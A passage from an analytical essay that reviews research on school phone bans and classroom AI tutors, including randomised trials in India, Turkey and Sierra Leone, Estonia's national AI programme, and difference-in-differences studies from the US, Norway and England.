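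The experiment supports the idea behind the pacts more than the pacts themselves, because its students were adults who valued an exit that would include them, whereas parents sign on behalf of children who may disagree. Some of the researchers founded Nomo, a company that organises collective breaks from social media, so they have a commercial interest in voluntary group limits.

A pact among parents against chatbots would be harder to keep than one against smartphones. Other parents soon notice when a child brings a new phone to school, but they can't tell when she uses a chatbot on the family computer.

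### Phones in a box

A rule about phones in class is much easier to check. Alp Sungu of the Wharton School and two colleagues tested one with nearly 17,000 students at 10 higher education institutions in India, as Wharton Magazine's *Can Classroom Cell Phone Bans Boost Grades* reported. They randomly assigned whole cohorts either to put their phones in a box at the start of each lecture or to carry on as usual. The experiment ran for a semester, from February to May 2024.

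The researchers assigned whole cohorts, so the experiment tested a rule for the whole class. If they had picked individual students, someone without a phone might have sat next to someone scrolling through theirs, and the distraction would have made the groups harder to compare.

Grades rose by 0.086 standard deviations (a measure of how widely grades are spread) in the 2025 version of the paper, while Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Classroom Cell Phone Bans Boost Grades* reports 0.07. Either gain would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 53rd percentile. Students with lower previous grades gained 0.161 standard deviations, according to Silicon Canals, which would move a student from the middle to about the 56th percentile.

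Grimoire Manor's *Did a Large Study Really Provide a "Ringing Endorsement"* dismissed the average gain as probably statistical noise, but a small effect is not necessarily noise. If the researchers had assigned 17,000 students individually, chance alone would typically have moved the result by only about 0.015. They assigned cohorts instead, which makes the estimate less precise, so the number of students overstates the strength of the evidence. The article's stronger objection is that well-being, motivation and overall digital use did not change significantly.

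Results in the classroom were also mixed. In spot checks, observers thought the students without phones looked more distracted, although the students did not report this themselves. The abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A new RCT on banning smartphones in the classroom* (2025), suggests that these students may have been missing the habit of checking their phones. Students who had been through the ban nevertheless became more supportive of such rules. This suggests that opposition before a rule starts may not last, which is encouraging for the rule's legitimacy.

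These results apply only partly to children. The college students were adults, and the ban did not cover their breaks. A 13-year-old could gain more from a ban if she finds a phone harder to ignore, or less if her teachers already keep phones out of sight. The trial also lasted only one semester. Studies of bans in ordinary schools cover children, but most lack random assignment.

LSE's *We shouldn't ban smartphones in the classroom for older teens* (2025) describes another experiment, in which older teenagers learned more when teachers built phones into lessons and guided their use. This complicates the case for a ban in every lesson but is consistent with the Indian result, because Sungu and his colleagues compared a ban with business as usual, not with guided use. A school can reasonably collect phones by default and let a teacher hand them out for a task. A state law banning phones from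 every lesson would prevent this.

The Indian trial supports a rule set by a class or an institution, with a box for the phones and someone to check that students use it. It does not show that a state must impose the rule, because the institutions achieved the gain without a law. A state would need another reason to step in, such as schools that want to collect phones but feel unable to overrule parents who object.

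### An ordinary chatbot and a guarded tutor

Storing phones in a box stops them from helping or harming students until the lecture ends. A school that allows AI also has to choose which version students will use, and this choice mattered a great deal in a trial at a large Turkish high school.

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) compared three ways of practising mathematics among nearly 1,000 students. One group used a chatbot that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used a guarded tutor, built on the same model but instructed to protect learning by giving hints instead of the answer. A control group practised without AI. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial took place in autumn 2023 in about fifty classrooms in grades 9 to 11, with four 90-minute sessions.

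| Group | Practice, compared with no AI | Later exam without AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% better | 17% worse |
| Guarded tutor | 127% better | About the same |

Students who had practiced with the ordinary chatbot scored about a sixth lower on the exam than the control group. The researchers concluded that these students had used it as a crutch during practice. A teacher who had seen only the practice work would have thought that both AI groups were well ahead.

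The guarded tutor removed most of the harm, but KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students who practised without AI scored just as well. A school would need a reason other than better scores to pay for such a tutor, such as saving teachers time.

The trial used GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, which is now several generations old. Newer models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, which could make them better tutors but could also make copying their answers more tempting. A trial from 2023 cannot show which effect is larger. The comparison between the two designs will probably stay valid longer than the percentages, because any chatbot that gives a student a finished answer lets her skip the thinking.

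More recent trials are more encouraging. The Context's *DeepMind's Sierra Leone RCT* (2026) reports an eight-week trial by Google DeepMind with 1,763 junior secondary students in 12 schools. Students used Guided Learning, a teaching mode in Google's Gemini, and finished 0.258 standard deviations ahead of the control group in mathematics, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. The strongest students gained most, however, whereas in the Indian phone trial the weaker students gained more than average.

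The estimate that the Sierra Leone gain equals 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress assumes that students there normally gain only 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations a year. The same gain would equal fewer years of progress in a school system where students usually learn faster. Google DeepMind was testing its own company's product, but it registered its plan in advance, which limits how much it could choose favourable results afterwards.

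OpenAI tested its own study mode with more than 300 college students. Students who used it scored roughly 15% higher than the control group in microeconomics, but the results differed by subject, according to TechDefused's *OpenAI launches framework to track how AI affects student learning over time*.

Reviews of the research broadly agree with the Turkish trial. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) found that AI generally improved students' work while they had it, but results were mixed once they worked without it. Tools with teaching guardrails looked more promising than general chatbots. The review included only 20 studies with strong causal evidence, none of them on students in American schools. By November, Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) included 52 such studies, and five of the new ones were on students in American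 schools. The evidence is growing fast, but it is still a small basis for a national rule on how students should use AI.

### Estonia's national programme

Estonia also has a guarded tutor, a special version of ChatGPT that its AI Leap programme offers to upper secondary schools across the country. Apolitical's *AI Leap* describes a student asking for an essay on the Greek gods; the chatbot first asks what the essay is for and whether she is short of time. Educational psychologists wrote 19 criteria for its behaviour, such as prompting students to catch their own mistakes, and the programme keeps testing the app against them.

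Teachers received AI accounts and training from August 2025. Students in grades 10 and 11 got the app in late January 2026, after a change in the law gave schools a legal basis for using AI in lessons.

Many of those students have shown little interest. Of the 19,674 students invited, 12,417 had opened an account by May 2026 and 5,705 (29%) used the app that month, according to TI-Hüpe (2026), the foundation that runs the programme. In a survey that spring, students rated their satisfaction at 3.07 out of 5, against a target of 4.2. Only 20% were enthusiastic enough to count as promoters of the app, and nearly half counted as detractors. Some complained that it asked too many questions or that ordinary ChatGPT was better.

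Only 182 students answered that survey, so its averages are rough. But the complaint makes sense, because a tutor that refuses to write the essay is less convenient than a free chatbot that will. That refusal may protect learning, but it also gives students a reason to use the chatbot instead.

Teachers were more positive about AI in their own work, where they reported saving an average of 1.8 hours a week, but they worried more about their students. Brookings reported that 73.4% agreed that students could produce good work without being able to explain the reasoning behind it. Between 64% and 90% of Estonian students were already using commercial tools such as ChatGPT for schoolwork, so the teachers may have been seeing the effects of those tools. Brookings therefore goes too far in taking the teachers' answers as a sign that even carefully designed tools can have unintended consequences.

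None of these figures measures learning. The University of Tartu is running a randomised trial with Stanford University and OpenAI that covers more than 9,000 students and combines standardised tests with students' chat logs. TI-Hüpe plans to publish interim results in the 2026/27 school year and the full impact results a year later. OpenAI supplies the app and helps to study it. According to a Korean summary of its report, *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), the company has warned that account activations, usage and satisfaction are not evidence of learning, and has urged governments to require independent evaluations that suppliers cannot refuse.

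In Estonia, a national body negotiated the design of the app and the rule that OpenAI may not train its models on students' conversations, which a single school could hardly have obtained. It let teachers and students decide how much to use the app and how. Even so, a risk assessment that AI Leap commissioned from the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics warned that schools might lack the means and control to meet their legal duties when they use the app.

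### What a limit on minutes misses

Both AI groups in the Turkish trial had the same four sessions, for six hours in total. One group's chatbot harmed exam results and the other's largely did not, but a cap on hours of classroom AI would have affected both equally. A cap of six hours a term would have allowed all of the sessions, and a cap of three hours would have halved the use of both chatbots.

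Suppose, as a simplification, that every minute with a chatbot has the same effect on learning. A limit on minutes then reduces the harm from a harmful chatbot or the benefit from a helpful one, but it cannot make a harmful chatbot helpful. Northfield and Southfield, the two towns that wanted 0 and 60 minutes of AI, might agree about learning but have different chatbots in mind.

The amount of screen time still matters for some purposes. For example, a teacher may want an hour without screens so that students talk to one another, however good the software is. But a school that wants to protect learning also has to choose which software students use.

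A district can use a purchasing rule to refuse chatbots that give full answers during practice, require that teachers be able to lock the tutoring mode on, and ask for evidence from tests that students took without AI. Many districts have had no such evidence available. Accelerate's *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026) notes that Miami-Dade had provided Gemini to more than 105,000 high school students when there was barely any research on which tools improve results. Accelerate, an American education organisation, commissioned independent evaluations of classroom AI tools in the 2025–26 school year and has promised to publish a summary of each, including any with disappointing results.

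Purchasing rules should cover teachers' tools as well, because a limit on students' minutes of use would not affect how teachers use AI. *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, a draft paper by Sungu and other researchers, describes an experiment with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students at a private school chain in Turkey in spring 2025. Sungu told FutureEd that teachers may be letting AI produce homework and lesson plans with very little input, which lowers the quality.

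A purchasing rule does not cover the consumer chatbot a student uses at home, so changing that chatbot takes a product rule. The trials give lawmakers limited guidance on what such a rule should require for learning. A law that made every chatbot withhold answers from minors would rely heavily on evidence from mathematics lessons at one Turkish school. It would also block answers to everyday questions, such as a 15-year-old asking when the last bus leaves. A more modest law could require companies to offer a tutoring mode that a parent or teacher can lock on for homework, so that someone who knows what the student is supposed to be learning decides when to use it.

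## Before-and-after studies of school phone bans

Researchers in the Indian trial could assign phone boxes at random, but school bans rarely start that way. A principal, a district or a legislature decides, and researchers then have to estimate what would have happened without the ban. For years hardly anyone tried. In Chalkbeat's *A new study confirms a hunch* (2025), the economist David Figlio said that policy was moving well ahead of the evidence, which was "largely people's hunches". There are now studies from seven countries, but their results conflict, and it matters a good deal who made the rule in each study.

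### Subtracting the change that would have come anyway

Suppose Hillside School locks up its students' phones, and its average test score rises from 60 to 64 the next year. The ban may not have caused the rise, since an easier test could have raised scores everywhere. The average also rose at Riverside School, from 66 to 69, though Riverside did not change its phone rule.

| School | Before | After | Change |
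|---|---|---|---|
| Hillside, new ban | 60 | 64 | +4 |
| Riverside, no new rule | 66 | 69 | +3 |
| Difference between the changes | | | +1 |

Difference-in-differences uses Riverside's change to estimate what would have happened at Hillside without the ban. Subtracting that change from Hillside's gives an estimated effect of 1 point. Riverside's students scored higher from the start, but this doesn't in itself bias the estimate, because the method compares changes in scores rather than their levels. Researchers who compare strict and lenient schools at one point in time, as some recently did in England, can adjust only for the differences they have measured.

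The method assumes that Hillside would also have gained 3 points without the ban, an assumption called parallel trends. Nobody can observe that, so researchers check whether the two schools made similar gains in earlier years. If Hillside had usually gained 2 points a year while Riverside gained 3, the ban's true effect would be closer to 2 points than 1. Even if their earlier gains matched perfectly, the estimate could be wrong because a new principal who bans phones may also get stricter about homework, and the estimate would include the effect of both changes.

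Schools also adopt bans in different years, which researchers call staggered adoption. Older methods often included schools that already had a ban in the comparison group, which can make the estimates badly wrong. Suppose that scores would stay flat without bans, and that a ban raises them by 1 point in its first year and by a total of 3 points by its second. Hillside bans phones in 2023 and Lakeside in 2024. In 2024, Lakeside's scores rise by 1 point and Hillside's by another 2. Comparing the two makes Lakeside's ban appear to lower scores by 1 point, although both bans raised them. Newer methods avoid this problem by comparing each year's adopters only with schools that have no ban yet.

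### Lockable pouches in American schools

*The Effects of School Phone Bans* (Allcott, Baron and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed American study, covers one kind of ban, which uses fabric pouches from the company Yondr. Students put their phones in the pouches when they arrive, close the magnetic lock, and carry the pouches until the end of the day. Yondr gave the researchers its records on 4,607 public schools that had bought pouches since 2014. The main analysis covers schools that started using them in the school years ending in 2023 through 2025, including 1,777 with test scores. Schools and districts bought the pouches themselves, although some were in states that had begun to legislate.

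Before adopting the pouches, these schools had average scores well below those of other schools, and 58% of them were in cities, compared with 27% of the rest. The researchers gave more weight to comparison schools that resembled the adopters, and found that test scores in the two groups had followed similar paths beforehand. They also published their analysis plan in advance, which matters because the study relies on a supplier's data.

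Teachers at schools that switched to pouches recalled that 61% of students had used phones in class for personal reasons before the switch, and they put the figure at 13% afterwards. The figure also fell by 25 points at other schools, probably because many of them had adopted milder rules of their own, so the 48-point fall cannot all be attributed to the pouches. The difference between the two falls is 23 points. All of these figures depend on what teachers remember.

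Location data also suggest that phone use fell. Some apps record a phone's location, mostly while someone is using it. The number of these records, called pings, fell by about 16% in the first year with pouches and by 25% to 30% in the third. Students' use probably fell by more, because the counts include teachers' and visiting parents' phones, and a phone locked in a pouch can still send pings.

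Student well-being fell by about 0.2 standard deviations in the first year, but by the third year it was 0.16 standard deviations above where it would have been without phone pouches. For comparison, an earlier experiment found that giving up Facebook for four weeks raised well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. Matthew Gentzkow, one of the researchers, spoke of "solid evidence of real benefits" in Stanford University's *National study of school cellphone bans shows benefits are not immediate*.

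The data give only weak support for the claim that well-being falls and then recovers after schools adopt phone pouches, because no group of schools went through both. Schools that adopted pouches in 2023 saw little change at first and improved later. The sharp fall comes from schools that adopted them in 2025, for which the researchers had only one year of data. Well-being at the 2025 schools may recover, or those schools may simply differ from the 2023 ones. Only a small share of schools had run the well-being surveys.

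Test scores barely changed, with an average effect of −0.002 standard deviations, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out an average gain of more than about 0.008. High schools gained 0.024 in maths, enough to lift a typical student by about 0.9 percentile points, while middle schools lost about 0.012 across maths and English. The researchers suggest that younger students may have replaced their phones with other distractions. Phone use also fell less in middle schools, so they had the trouble of enforcing a new rule for a smaller benefit. Attendance, attention in class and online bullying showed no clear improvement.

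Pouches do not stop all phone use, so a perfectly enforced ban might achieve more. Allcott and colleagues estimated the possible gain by assuming that scores rise in proportion to the fall in use. If the pouches removed 80% of phone use, removing all of it could raise scores by at most 0.01 standard deviations. If they removed only 20%, the maximum would be about 0.04, which is still modest.

Burland, Carminucci and colleagues (2026) found a slightly better result in another study of pouches, *Phone-Free Schools and Achievement Growth*, which used data on 3.3 million students in about 4,600 schools. They found that strict bans with lockable pouches raised students' yearly progress in maths and reading by about 0.01 standard deviations, which they equate to one or two extra weeks of teaching. Prothero (2026), in *Students Made More Math, Reading Progress After Their Schools Banned Phones*,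 and Barshay (2026), in *Three studies in a row show teeny-tiny or zero academic gains*, both reported this result.

Burland and colleagues argue that such gains could add up over the years, just as the small yearly losses of the past decade did. If students kept each year's gain and added the next, they would be 0.03 standard deviations ahead after three years. Allcott and colleagues found no sign of this, and at the schools that adopted pouches in 2023, scores later fell slightly behind those of the comparison schools. But Allcott and colleagues used school averages on annual tests, while Burland and colleagues followed individual students from autumn to spring. This difference in methods could easily explain a disagreement of around a hundredth of a standard deviation.

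### A Florida district that went further than the state

In 2023, Florida became the first American state to restrict phones in schools by law, banning them during lessons. *The Impact of Cellphone Bans in Schools on Student Outcomes* (Figlio and Özek, 2025) examines one of the country's ten largest school districts, which went further and made students keep their phones silent and in their bags all day, including at lunch. Because the state and the district both set restrictions, the study cannot separate their effects.

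The ban applied to every school in the district at once, which left no schools without a ban for comparison. Figlio and Özek instead used pings to find where students had used their phones most before the ban. They subtracted the activity on teacher workdays, when students stay at home, and then compared the third of schools with the most student phone use to the third with the least. If the ban had an effect, the heavy-use schools should have changed more. Because the ban also affected the light-use schools, this comparison probably understates its effect.

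In the second year, scores at the heavy-use schools rose by 0.6 percentile points relative to the light-use schools. On the spring tests, which have the most serious consequences for students and schools, the gain was 1.1 points. The first-year gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

NBER's *School Cell Phone Bans and Student Achievement* shows that scores across the district rose by nearly 4 percentile points by the last test of the second year. Much of that rise also occurred at the light-use schools, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have put the ban's effect at several times what Figlio and Özek estimated.

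Unexcused absences fell by about half a percentage point, from roughly 7.5% of school days. The drop was larger in middle and high schools, where Figlio and Özek estimate it could explain nearly half the gain in scores. Total absences across the district did not clearly change, which is closer to what the pouch study found for attendance.

The Florida estimates are less secure than they look. The data include only one year before the ban, so the check on earlier trends relies on three rounds of tests. Heavy-use schools had a larger share of middle school students, and middle schools may have been recovering from the pandemic at a different pace. Figlio and Özek also treated each school's results from different test periods as independent when calculating the margin of error, which usually makes it too narrow.

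### Norway before its national recommendation

*Smartphone Bans, Student Outcomes and Mental Health* (Abrahamsson, 2024) covers a period when Norwegian schools set their own phone rules. In 2019, Abrahamsson asked all 1,187 of the country's middle schools whether and when they had restricted phones. She could match 477 of them with official records on students who finished grade 10 between 2010 and 2018. Slightly fewer than half of the bans were strict, meaning the school collected phones before class or asked students to leave them at home. The others were more lenient and might only require students to keep their phones on silent during lessons.

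Girls who had a ban from the start of middle school gained 0.08 standard deviations in overall grades and 0.22 in externally marked maths exams. They also made two or three fewer visits to specialists for psychological problems during middle school, a fall of almost 60%. Boys' grades and mental health did not change, but both boys and girls reported less bullying.

The fall in specialist visits is surprisingly large for a school phone ban, since Norwegian teenagers use their phones most in the evening. The share of girls who received any treatment did not change, so the whole fall came from fewer visits per patient. One study is not enough reason to expect the same result elsewhere.

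Abrahamsson's results are evidence about Norwegian schools that chose to ban phones, and are not direct evidence about a national recommendation or a binding national rule. The last students in her data left middle school in 2018, and she wrote in February 2024 that Norway had no national guidelines on phones in schools. A national recommendation came only after the period she studied. NHH's *Smartphones should be out of the classrooms* reports that a committee then voted down a proposal for a binding national rule, and that several members wanted to see first how the recommendation worked. Reports of her research often credit a national ban, as in the title of Upworthy's *Norway banned smart phones in schools and it has been very good*. The journal version of her paper dates from March 2026, which may add to the confusion.

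### England, Sweden, Spain and beyond

Schools also set their own phone rules in the English study that started this line of research. Louis-Philippe Beland and Richard Murphy found in 2016 that test scores rose after schools banned phones, especially among low-achieving students. They studied results from 2001 to 2011, and as Abrahamsson points out, smartphones barely existed for much of that time. Their findings may therefore be a poor guide to the effects of banning phones with apps like TikTok.

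Kessel, Hardardottir and Tyrefors (2019), in *The Impact of Banning Mobile Phones in Swedish Secondary Schools*, repeated much of the English study with schools in Sweden that had set their own rules. About 75% of the schools replied to their survey, compared with 45% in Norway. They found no effect on performance and could reject even small gains. But they had only school averages, which could hide a gain among the weakest students. The Swedish government has nonetheless decided to require every school to collect phones for the whole day from autumn 2026, according to The Guardian's *Sweden to implement nationwide mobile phone ban in schools* (2025).

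Pilar Beneito and Óscar Vicente-Chirivella found in 2022 that bullying fell in two Spanish regions after they banned phones in schools, and that scores on PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, rose in one. With only two regions, any other change in one of them at about the same time could be mistaken for an effect of the ban. Figlio and Özek describe their study as the first of a ban imposed by national, state or district policy, but Beneito and Vicente-Chirivella's study of regional bans came earlier.

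Guilherme Lichand and colleagues found that a district-wide ban in Rio de Janeiro improved test scores. In Chile, individual teachers made the rules, so Shi and Villarroel could compare the same student under a strict teacher in one subject and a lenient teacher in another (*The Consequences of Cellphone Restrictions in Classrooms*). Restrictions modestly reduced the use of phones for fun in class but did not measurably improve test scores.

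The table gives effects on scores and grades in the same units where possible, using the rule of thumb that 0.027 standard deviations equal about one percentile point. Allcott and colleagues use the same rule.

| Place | Who made the rule | Effect in standard deviations | Percentile points |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, pouches, school averages | Schools and districts | −0.002 overall; +0.024 in high school maths; −0.012 in middle schools | −0.1; +0.9; −0.4 |
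| US, pouches, individual students | Schools and districts | +0.01 per year | +0.4 per year |
| Florida | State, with a stricter district rule | +0.016 in the second year; +0.03 on spring tests | +0.6; +1.1 |
| Norway | Schools | Girls: +0.08 in grades, +0.22 in maths exams; no effect on boys' grades | Girls: +3; +8 |
| England | Schools | Gains, mainly for low achievers | |
| Sweden | Schools | No effect | |
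| Spain | Regions | Gains in one region of two | |
| Rio de Janeiro | School district | Gains | |
| Chile | Teachers | No measurable effect | |

### Why the results differ

Strictness alone doesn't explain why the results differ. In Norway, girls' grades improved most at the schools with the strictest bans, but locked pouches, which are stricter than almost any ban in the Norwegian study, had close to no effect on average scores. The effect of a ban also depends on the rule it replaces. About 62% of the pouch schools in the teacher survey had already told students to keep their phones out of sight, so for them the study measures the effect of adding a lock to an existing rule. A school that goes from no rule to locked pouches might gain more.

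Phone pings fell by two-thirds in Florida, where phones only had to stay in bags, and by much less at the pouch schools. These figures don't show that bags work better than locks, because the two studies adjusted for other phone activity differently. Figlio and Özek subtracted the activity of adults on teacher workdays, whereas Allcott and colleagues subtracted activity on weekends and at night, which leaves the teachers in. Students who comply fully with a phone rule can also still watch videos on a school laptop, which was hardly possible in a classroom in England in 2005.

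The studies also cover different lengths of time. Norwegian girls showed clear gains only when they had at least two years of middle school under a ban. Many of the American pouch schools had used pouches for just one year, which might explain some of the gap, though the 2023 adopters showed no gain in scores after three years. The choice of outcome matters too, because teachers award most Norwegian grades and may mark attentive students more generously. This cannot explain the maths result, because outsiders marked those exams. If boys gained nothing and girls gained 0.08 standard deviations in grades, the average Norwegian student gained about 0.04, which is still several times the American estimates.

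Self-selection is harder to deal with. Schools that buy pouches may have a worse phone problem than others, or a more energetic principal. In the teacher survey, about 23% of adopters said that another major change, such as new leadership, had happened around the same time. Abrahamsson found that students' grades, mental health and bullying did not predict when a Norwegian school would adopt a ban. That makes it more likely that her estimates are right for the schools in her study, but it does not show what a ban would do at schools that never wanted one.

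### The first year, and who gets suspended

In Florida, suspensions rose when the punishments began, about a month after the ban. According to Education Next's *Can Banning Cellphones Save Student Learning?*, the district gave students a grace period until early September 2023. After that, staff could take a student's phone for the rest of the day, and the student could be suspended. Suspensions more than doubled from one month to the next. They usually rise after the first weeks of term, but they were also about 25% higher than in the same month a year earlier. Figlio and Özek estimated a 12% increase over the first year by comparing schools with heavy and light phone use.

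In-school suspensions of Black students rose by about 30%, or 48 a month for every 10,000 students, while the study found no clear increase for White or Hispanic students. Black students at the comparison schools already received such suspensions more than twice as often as White students. The Hechinger Report noted that it is unclear from the records whether students first got a warning or a lighter punishment. It is therefore hard to know whether Black students broke the rule more often or staff punished them more harshly for the same behavior.

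Suspensions fell back in the second year, including for Black students, but out-of-school suspensions in middle and high schools stayed about 17% above the comparison level. Black students, who bore most of the punishment, gained about as much as White students on that year's spring tests. A student who missed lessons in the first year because of a suspension may still have lost more than she gained.

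Suspensions also rose in the pouch schools, by about 16% in the first year, and then returned to normal. At California's suspension rates, that increase means about five more suspended students in a school of 1,000. A locked pouch should leave less to argue about than a phone in a bag, but students can still try to get around it, and they may also quarrel more with one another without their phones.

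Neither study compared light penalties with heavy ones, but a district can copy the Florida rule without copying its punishments. In the long-lasting commons that Elinor Ostrom studied, people who broke the rules first faced small sanctions. Taking a phone until the end of the day is also a small sanction, and it keeps the student in class. A district could also publish its suspensions by race each month during the first year, so that it notices any gap before the year ends.

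### Rules that schools chose and rules that others imposed

Suppose a state has 100 schools and 20 of them choose to ban phones. Their principals believe in the ban and enforce it, and scores there rise by 3 percentile points. The other 80 principals have no interest in a ban. If the state forced them to adopt one, they would do the minimum, and scores at their schools would rise by half a point.

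A perfect difference-in-differences study of the 20 schools that volunteered would correctly find an effect of 3 points at those schools. But a state law would change nothing there, because they already had a ban. It would add half a point at the other 80 schools, or 0.4 points on average across the state. A legislator who read the study and expected 3 points from the law would overestimate its effect by a factor of more than seven. Anyone who cites the phone studies in support of a statewide ban on AI in class makes the same mistake.

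Schools that did not volunteer for a ban could also benefit more from one than schools that did. Some principals may want a ban but fear parents' objections, and a state law would let them blame the state. Others may not have noticed how much their students use their phones. Results from volunteers therefore cannot show how a mandatory ban would affect other schools.

Phone bans imposed on schools have so far done reasonably well on test scores. Scores rose in the Florida district, one of the two Spanish regions and Rio de Janeiro, and no individual school there had chosen the ban. This is good evidence that a ban can work without each principal's agreement, but a district is much closer to its schools than a legislature is.

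There is less evidence on state laws themselves. *Youth Mental Health and School Smartphone Bans* (Saffer, 2026) used yearly data on about 11,500 teenagers aged 14 to 17, when 21 states enforced a ban. It found no evidence that the bans had improved mental health. It also found that students did not make up for the lost screen time after school, which removes one common objection to bans. But the data cover only a short time after most of the bans began, and the Norwegian and pouch studies both suggest that any benefit to well-being would take longer to appear.

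No study has directly compared chosen with imposed bans. Burland and colleagues come closest, because they estimated the effects of both pouches, which some schools choose, and state bans, and found gains of similar size. This is weak evidence that imposing a rule loses little. The researchers warn that scores in the states that adopted bans may already have been on a different path, which puts the parallel-trends assumption in doubt for the state-ban estimate. They also had only one school year of data on the state bans, 2025–26. And the two kinds of ban differ in strictness as well as in who chose them, since a state law may let students keep their phones in their bags. Comparing a weak rule that everyone must follow with a strict rule that some schools choose cannot show how much the choice itself matters.

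Which American bans count as chosen is unclear. Yondr sent some of its pouches to whole districts, and the researchers left out those districts when they could not tell which schools had received the pouches. When a superintendent buys pouches for every school, the district has chosen the rule, but a principal or teacher there may feel that someone else imposed it. A study comparing chosen and imposed rules would have to ask the people who enforce them which kind they think they have.

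Some Swedish schools were already collecting phones before autumn 2026, when a national rule required the others to start. Researchers could compare the first years of phone collection at the schools that were required to start with the first years at the schools that had chosen to. Because the two groups started at different times, researchers would need to subtract the changes in each period at schools whose phone rule stayed the same. A state that has not yet acted could learn more by offering free pouches to a random half of the schools that want them and requiring them at a random half of the schools that do not. It would then know the effect in each group, though the requirement would anger some principals.

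## Comparisons of schools and states with different phone rules

The SMART Schools programme at the University of Birmingham, the best-known English research on school phone rules, compared schools that already had different rules and did not follow any school through a change of rule. Pupils reported how much they used their phones over the whole day, including the hours when no school rule applied.

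### Thirty schools in England

In *School phone policies and their association with mental wellbeing, phone use*, Goodyear, Randhawa and colleagues (2025) studied 1,227 pupils aged 12 to 15 between November 2022 and November 2023. The 20 "restrictive" schools banned recreational phone use throughout the school day, while the 10 "permissive" schools allowed it, usually only at breaks or in certain areas. The researchers surveyed two classes in each school, gave pupils wrist monitors that recorded sleep and physical activity for a week, and asked form teachers about attainment and behaviour.

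The table gives the differences adjusted for the schools' intakes. The last column shows the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data.

| Outcome | Restrictive schools, compared with permissive ones | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Phone use in school hours | 40 minutes less | 26 to 55 minutes less |
| Phone use over a whole weekday | About the same | 29 minutes less to 32 minutes more |
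| Phone use on a weekend day | 35 minutes more | 19 minutes less to 90 minutes more |
| Mental well-being, on a scale from 14 to 70 | 0.5 points lower | 2.1 points lower to 1.1 points higher |
| Odds of being below target in maths | About the same | 55% lower to 127% higher |

Only the difference during school hours is clearly more than chance variation. The researchers also found no clear differences in anxiety, depression, sleep, physical activity or disruptive behaviour.

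The null result for well-being is more informative than the one for maths. The well-being estimate makes a gain as large as 3 points, the smallest difference the researchers regarded as important, unlikely. The maths estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be a large benefit or a large harm.

The researchers could also have missed a small gain in well-being. Across all the schools, pupils scored about half a point lower on well-being for each extra hour of weekday phone use. If phones caused that whole difference and pupils never made up the 40 minutes of phone use they lost at school, a restrictive rule would raise well-being by only about 0.35 points. The researchers had planned a study large enough to detect a difference of 3 points. A ban could still help in other ways, for example by getting pupils to talk at lunch, but the reduction in screen time was probably too small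 to do much by itself.

### What a single comparison can miss

Suppose well-being at Hillside School averages 44. The head blames phones and bans them, and the average rises to 47. Riverside School allows phones, which never caused much trouble there, and its average was 47 all along. A researcher who compares the two schools after the ban will find no difference in well-being, although the ban raised Hillside's average by 3 points.

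Goodyear and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by inviting schools with similar characteristics and adjusting for the remaining differences. Before adjustment, pupils at restrictive schools scored 1.6 points lower on well-being than pupils at permissive schools. Adjustment removed about two-thirds of that gap, which is reassuring about the differences the researchers measured but shows how much the schools differed. Three of the ten permissive schools selected their pupils, compared with one of the twenty restrictive schools. Only about a tenth of the schools the researchers invited took part.

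*Flaws in a Recent Lancet Study on Phone Use in Schools* makes further criticisms in After Babel, the newsletter of Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist who campaigns for phone-free schools. It points out that nine of the ten permissive schools already kept phones out of lessons, while 16 of the 20 restrictive ones let pupils keep them in their bags. It also objects that the attainment measure was only whether a teacher rated a pupil as below target, and that the figures for phone use were unreliable. The researchers had asked pupils to copy their screen time from their phones, but nearly a third reported more time on social media than on the phone altogether. The researchers then used pupils' own estimates, but some of those also put time on social media above total phone time.

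The researchers had answers to some of these criticisms. They repeated the analysis with only the four restrictive schools where pupils had no access to their phones, and again found no significant benefit. They also told After Babel by email that leaving out the pupils with inconsistent estimates did not change the main result. After Babel argued that the analysis did not account for phone use at home, which may have been heavier among pupils at restrictive schools. But the researchers had run a check that adjusted for weekend phone use, and it did not change the findings.

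Four schools are too few to settle whether locking phones away works better than leaving them in bags. Goodyear and colleagues mostly compared two similar policies, a ban in lessons and a ban that also covered breaks, so their main result provides little evidence of what would happen if a school with no phone rule adopted one.

The researchers acknowledged that their design could not establish cause and effect, but they wrote that the intended benefits of restrictive policies "are not realised", which is too strong a claim for a comparison of this kind. Weiss and Bonell (2025), in *Smartphone use and mental health*, a commentary in the same journal, were more cautious and suggested that bans might still help schools to function and pupils to engage with lessons.

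### The hours a school cannot reach

If pupils at restrictive schools used their phones for 40 minutes less at school than other pupils but just as much over the whole day, they must have used them more at home. They may have been making up for the phone time they missed at school, or they may already have been heavier users. The weekend difference between the two groups slightly favours the second explanation, because no school rule applies on a Saturday, but it could be due to chance.

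Some pupils do make up the phone time they lose at school. The Birmingham team held 40 focus groups with 177 pupils, parents and staff at three restrictive and four permissive schools for *How school phone policies influence adolescent phone use and wellbeing (SMART Schools)* (2026). University of Birmingham's *School phone bans or not, digital lives of students* reports that pupils at restrictive schools admitted to skipping homework, turning down exercise and losing sleep to catch up on their phones. Focus groups in seven schools cannot show how common this is, and Saffer's data on American teenagers showed no catching up.

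The interviews also showed that evening arguments in group chats turned into confrontations at school the next day, even where pupils could not use their phones. Pupils and teachers at restrictive schools did describe more face-to-face conversation. At permissive schools, pupils photographed others without permission, but staff thought that phones helped some pupils who had few friends at school.

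Whether or not pupils make up the time, a school rule covers only a small part of their phone use. Pupils in the main study used their phones for about four to six hours a day, so a cut of 40 minutes would be at most a sixth of the total. This is the most relevant finding for AI, because it suggests that school rules would have a similarly limited reach. A school may have good reasons to block companion chatbots until 3.30 p.m., but the block is unlikely to change what pupils tell them at night.

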